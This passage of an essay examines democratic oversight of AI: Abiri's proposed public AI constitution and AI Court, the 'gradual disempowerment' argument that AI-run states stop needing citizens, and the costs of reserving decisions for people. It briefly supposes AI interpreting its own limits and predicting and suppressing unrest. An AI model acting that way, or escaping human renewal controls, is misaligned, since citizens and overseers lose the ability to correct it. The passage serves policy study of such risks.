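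The drafting would have four stages. The government would first teach people about AI, then collect their concerns through hearings and online consultations. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives would write the text, partly in private so that they could bargain candidly. Finally, the public would debate the draft and ratify it, perhaps in a referendum.

Abiri also proposes an AI Court. If a bank's software refused loans to qualified people in minority neighbourhoods more often than to similar white applicants, somebody could sue. The court would decide whether the refusals broke the constitution's principle of fairness, and developers would use the ruling to train later models. Independent auditors could test whether models followed the constitution, and the state could fine companies that ignored it or give those that complied protection from some lawsuits.

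A small trial suggests that the training is feasible. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them using Polis. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. The model performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less bias on several measures. But Anthropic organised the process and was free to ignore the result, so the trial did not test whether a public could bind a company.

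Abiri calls his proposal a thought experiment and raises several difficulties with it. Knowing a model's principles does not explain why it made a particular decision. Companies cannot retrain a model after every court ruling, so a person who wins her case may have to wait for the next version. Small countries may be unable to make foreign companies comply. In the United States, a company might argue that the AI constitution forces it to express the state's opinions, which the First Amendment generally forbids. Abiri responds with a theory of free speech that allows the state to improve public debate, but he does not settle the question.

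Interpretation is another problem. "Treat people fairly" could support the pool, the clinic or the library, so whoever applies the principle makes much of the decision. If judges routinely asked the machine what the constitution meant, the machine would in effect interpret its own limits. The judges would have to be willing to overrule it and able to have their ruling enforced.

Public Constitutional AI would have a large effect if models reliably followed the constitution, although each citizen's share in writing it would be tiny. Citizens would have the most say in the consultations and the final vote, and the least in the private drafting. The proposal's main strength is its AI Court, which would give people a regular way to challenge a system without first having to win an election.

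### Why those in power would comply

All these institutions would constrain people who may be powerful enough to ignore them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states respond to their citizens partly because they depend on them. Citizens do the work that produces tax revenue, and they serve as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. This dependence may give citizens more control over the state than elections do, although elections are more visible.

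If machines did most of this work, a government would lose less by ignoring citizens. This could happen without a coup or a plan, as companies adopted better machines to keep up with competitors and states did the same to keep up with rivals. Citizens could go on voting while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing law was. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that both citizens and politicians could eventually lose control of high-level decisions.

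The historical case for this argument is plausible but incomplete. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* points out that industrialisation brought workers together in cities, where they could organise strikes, while governments came to depend on ordinary people's taxes and willingness to fight. But it acknowledges that there is no single accepted theory of which changes caused democracy. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives a bolder account in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that democracy spread through competitive pressure because countries that educated and empowered their citizens had better armies and economies. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, also treats modern democracy as the product of unusual conditions that may not last.

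Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial test because their governments need less from their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments give many citizens a comfortable life but little say in how they are ruled. This makes them better examples of what an AI-funded state might become.

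Oil does not always have this effect, and researchers disagree about the general pattern. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil hinders democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, reported in 2011 that it generally does not. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remained one, which suggests that institutions are more likely to survive if they are already strong when the government stops needing its citizens' money.

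Pensioners are another reason for doubt. Few of them work or could fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet politicians court them because they vote. So votes can protect people the state does not otherwise need. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who care about them and expect to grow old themselves. If the state needed hardly anyone, there would be no such group to defend the rest.

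In reply to the wider argument, Goldstein and Salib (2026) contend in *Liberalism Forever* that such forecasts underestimate the institutions that brought liberal societies through earlier predicted crises. But governments still needed their citizens in those crises, so this is only partly reassuring. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues instead that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI shares human aims, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. The results may be good, but citizens would still need a way to find out if that changed.

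The same essay discusses whether people could respond to the problems as they emerge. They could if they noticed in time and still had enough power to act. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict and stop unrest before it put any pressure on the government. Waiting for clear evidence of decline is therefore risky, which is a reason to set up binding assemblies or an AI Court while governments still have something to lose by ignoring them.

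Money alone would not solve the problem. Supporters of the token tax, a tax on the use of AI, want governments to pass it before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax could keep people out of poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution would leave citizens dependent on the state and give it economic power over them.

A country could make its government depend on citizens by law. For example, the machine's authority could expire every year unless an assembly chosen by lot renewed it. Engineers could enforce this by making the system stop working without codes from several independent bodies. A ruler with a loyal robot army could still seize the codes, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. But annual renewal would at least force such a ruler to break the law openly,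 while some people might still be able to stop him.

### The price of deciding for ourselves

If the machine's judgment is better, each design has a price.

| Design | Cost in speed | Cost in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed draft votes | Days or weeks for people to reply | High when most people prefer a worse option, because the drafts follow their preferences |
| Binding assemblies | Months for each question | Low if members recognise good advice, high if they reject it |
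| Polis and the Habermas Machine | Hours to weeks | A popular compromise may be worse than the machine's choice |
| AI outside formal decisions | Officials do all the drafting and checking themselves | They make mistakes the machine would have avoided |
| Reserved decisions | Slow only for reserved subjects, though a constitution may take years | Few extra mistakes, but a badly chosen value affects everything the machine does |

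Reserving only some decisions for citizens limits the number of extra mistakes. Suppose the machine gets 5 decisions in 100 wrong and citizens get 15 wrong. If citizens made all 100 decisions, there would be ten more mistakes than if the machine made them. If citizens made only 10 and the machine made the other 90, there would be about one more. But people would presumably reserve the most important subjects, so that one mistake could be as serious as starting a war.

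Citizens can reduce the disadvantages of deciding for themselves by consulting the machine first. But if they always follow its advice, they may be no better than officials who approve whatever the software recommends, so an assembly would still need to be tested with deliberately flawed recommendations.

A town can also save time by letting the machine act first and giving residents 60 days to reverse its decision. This would work for bus timetables and most budgets. It would not work for demolishing a neighbourhood, where residents should decide first, or for opening a floodgate during a storm, where there is no time to consult anyone.

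Delay can harm people even when citizens decide well. If the machine would have opened a clinic in March and an assembly approves the same clinic in September, patients go without it for six months, even if the assembly's members learned a great deal and are proud of their decision.
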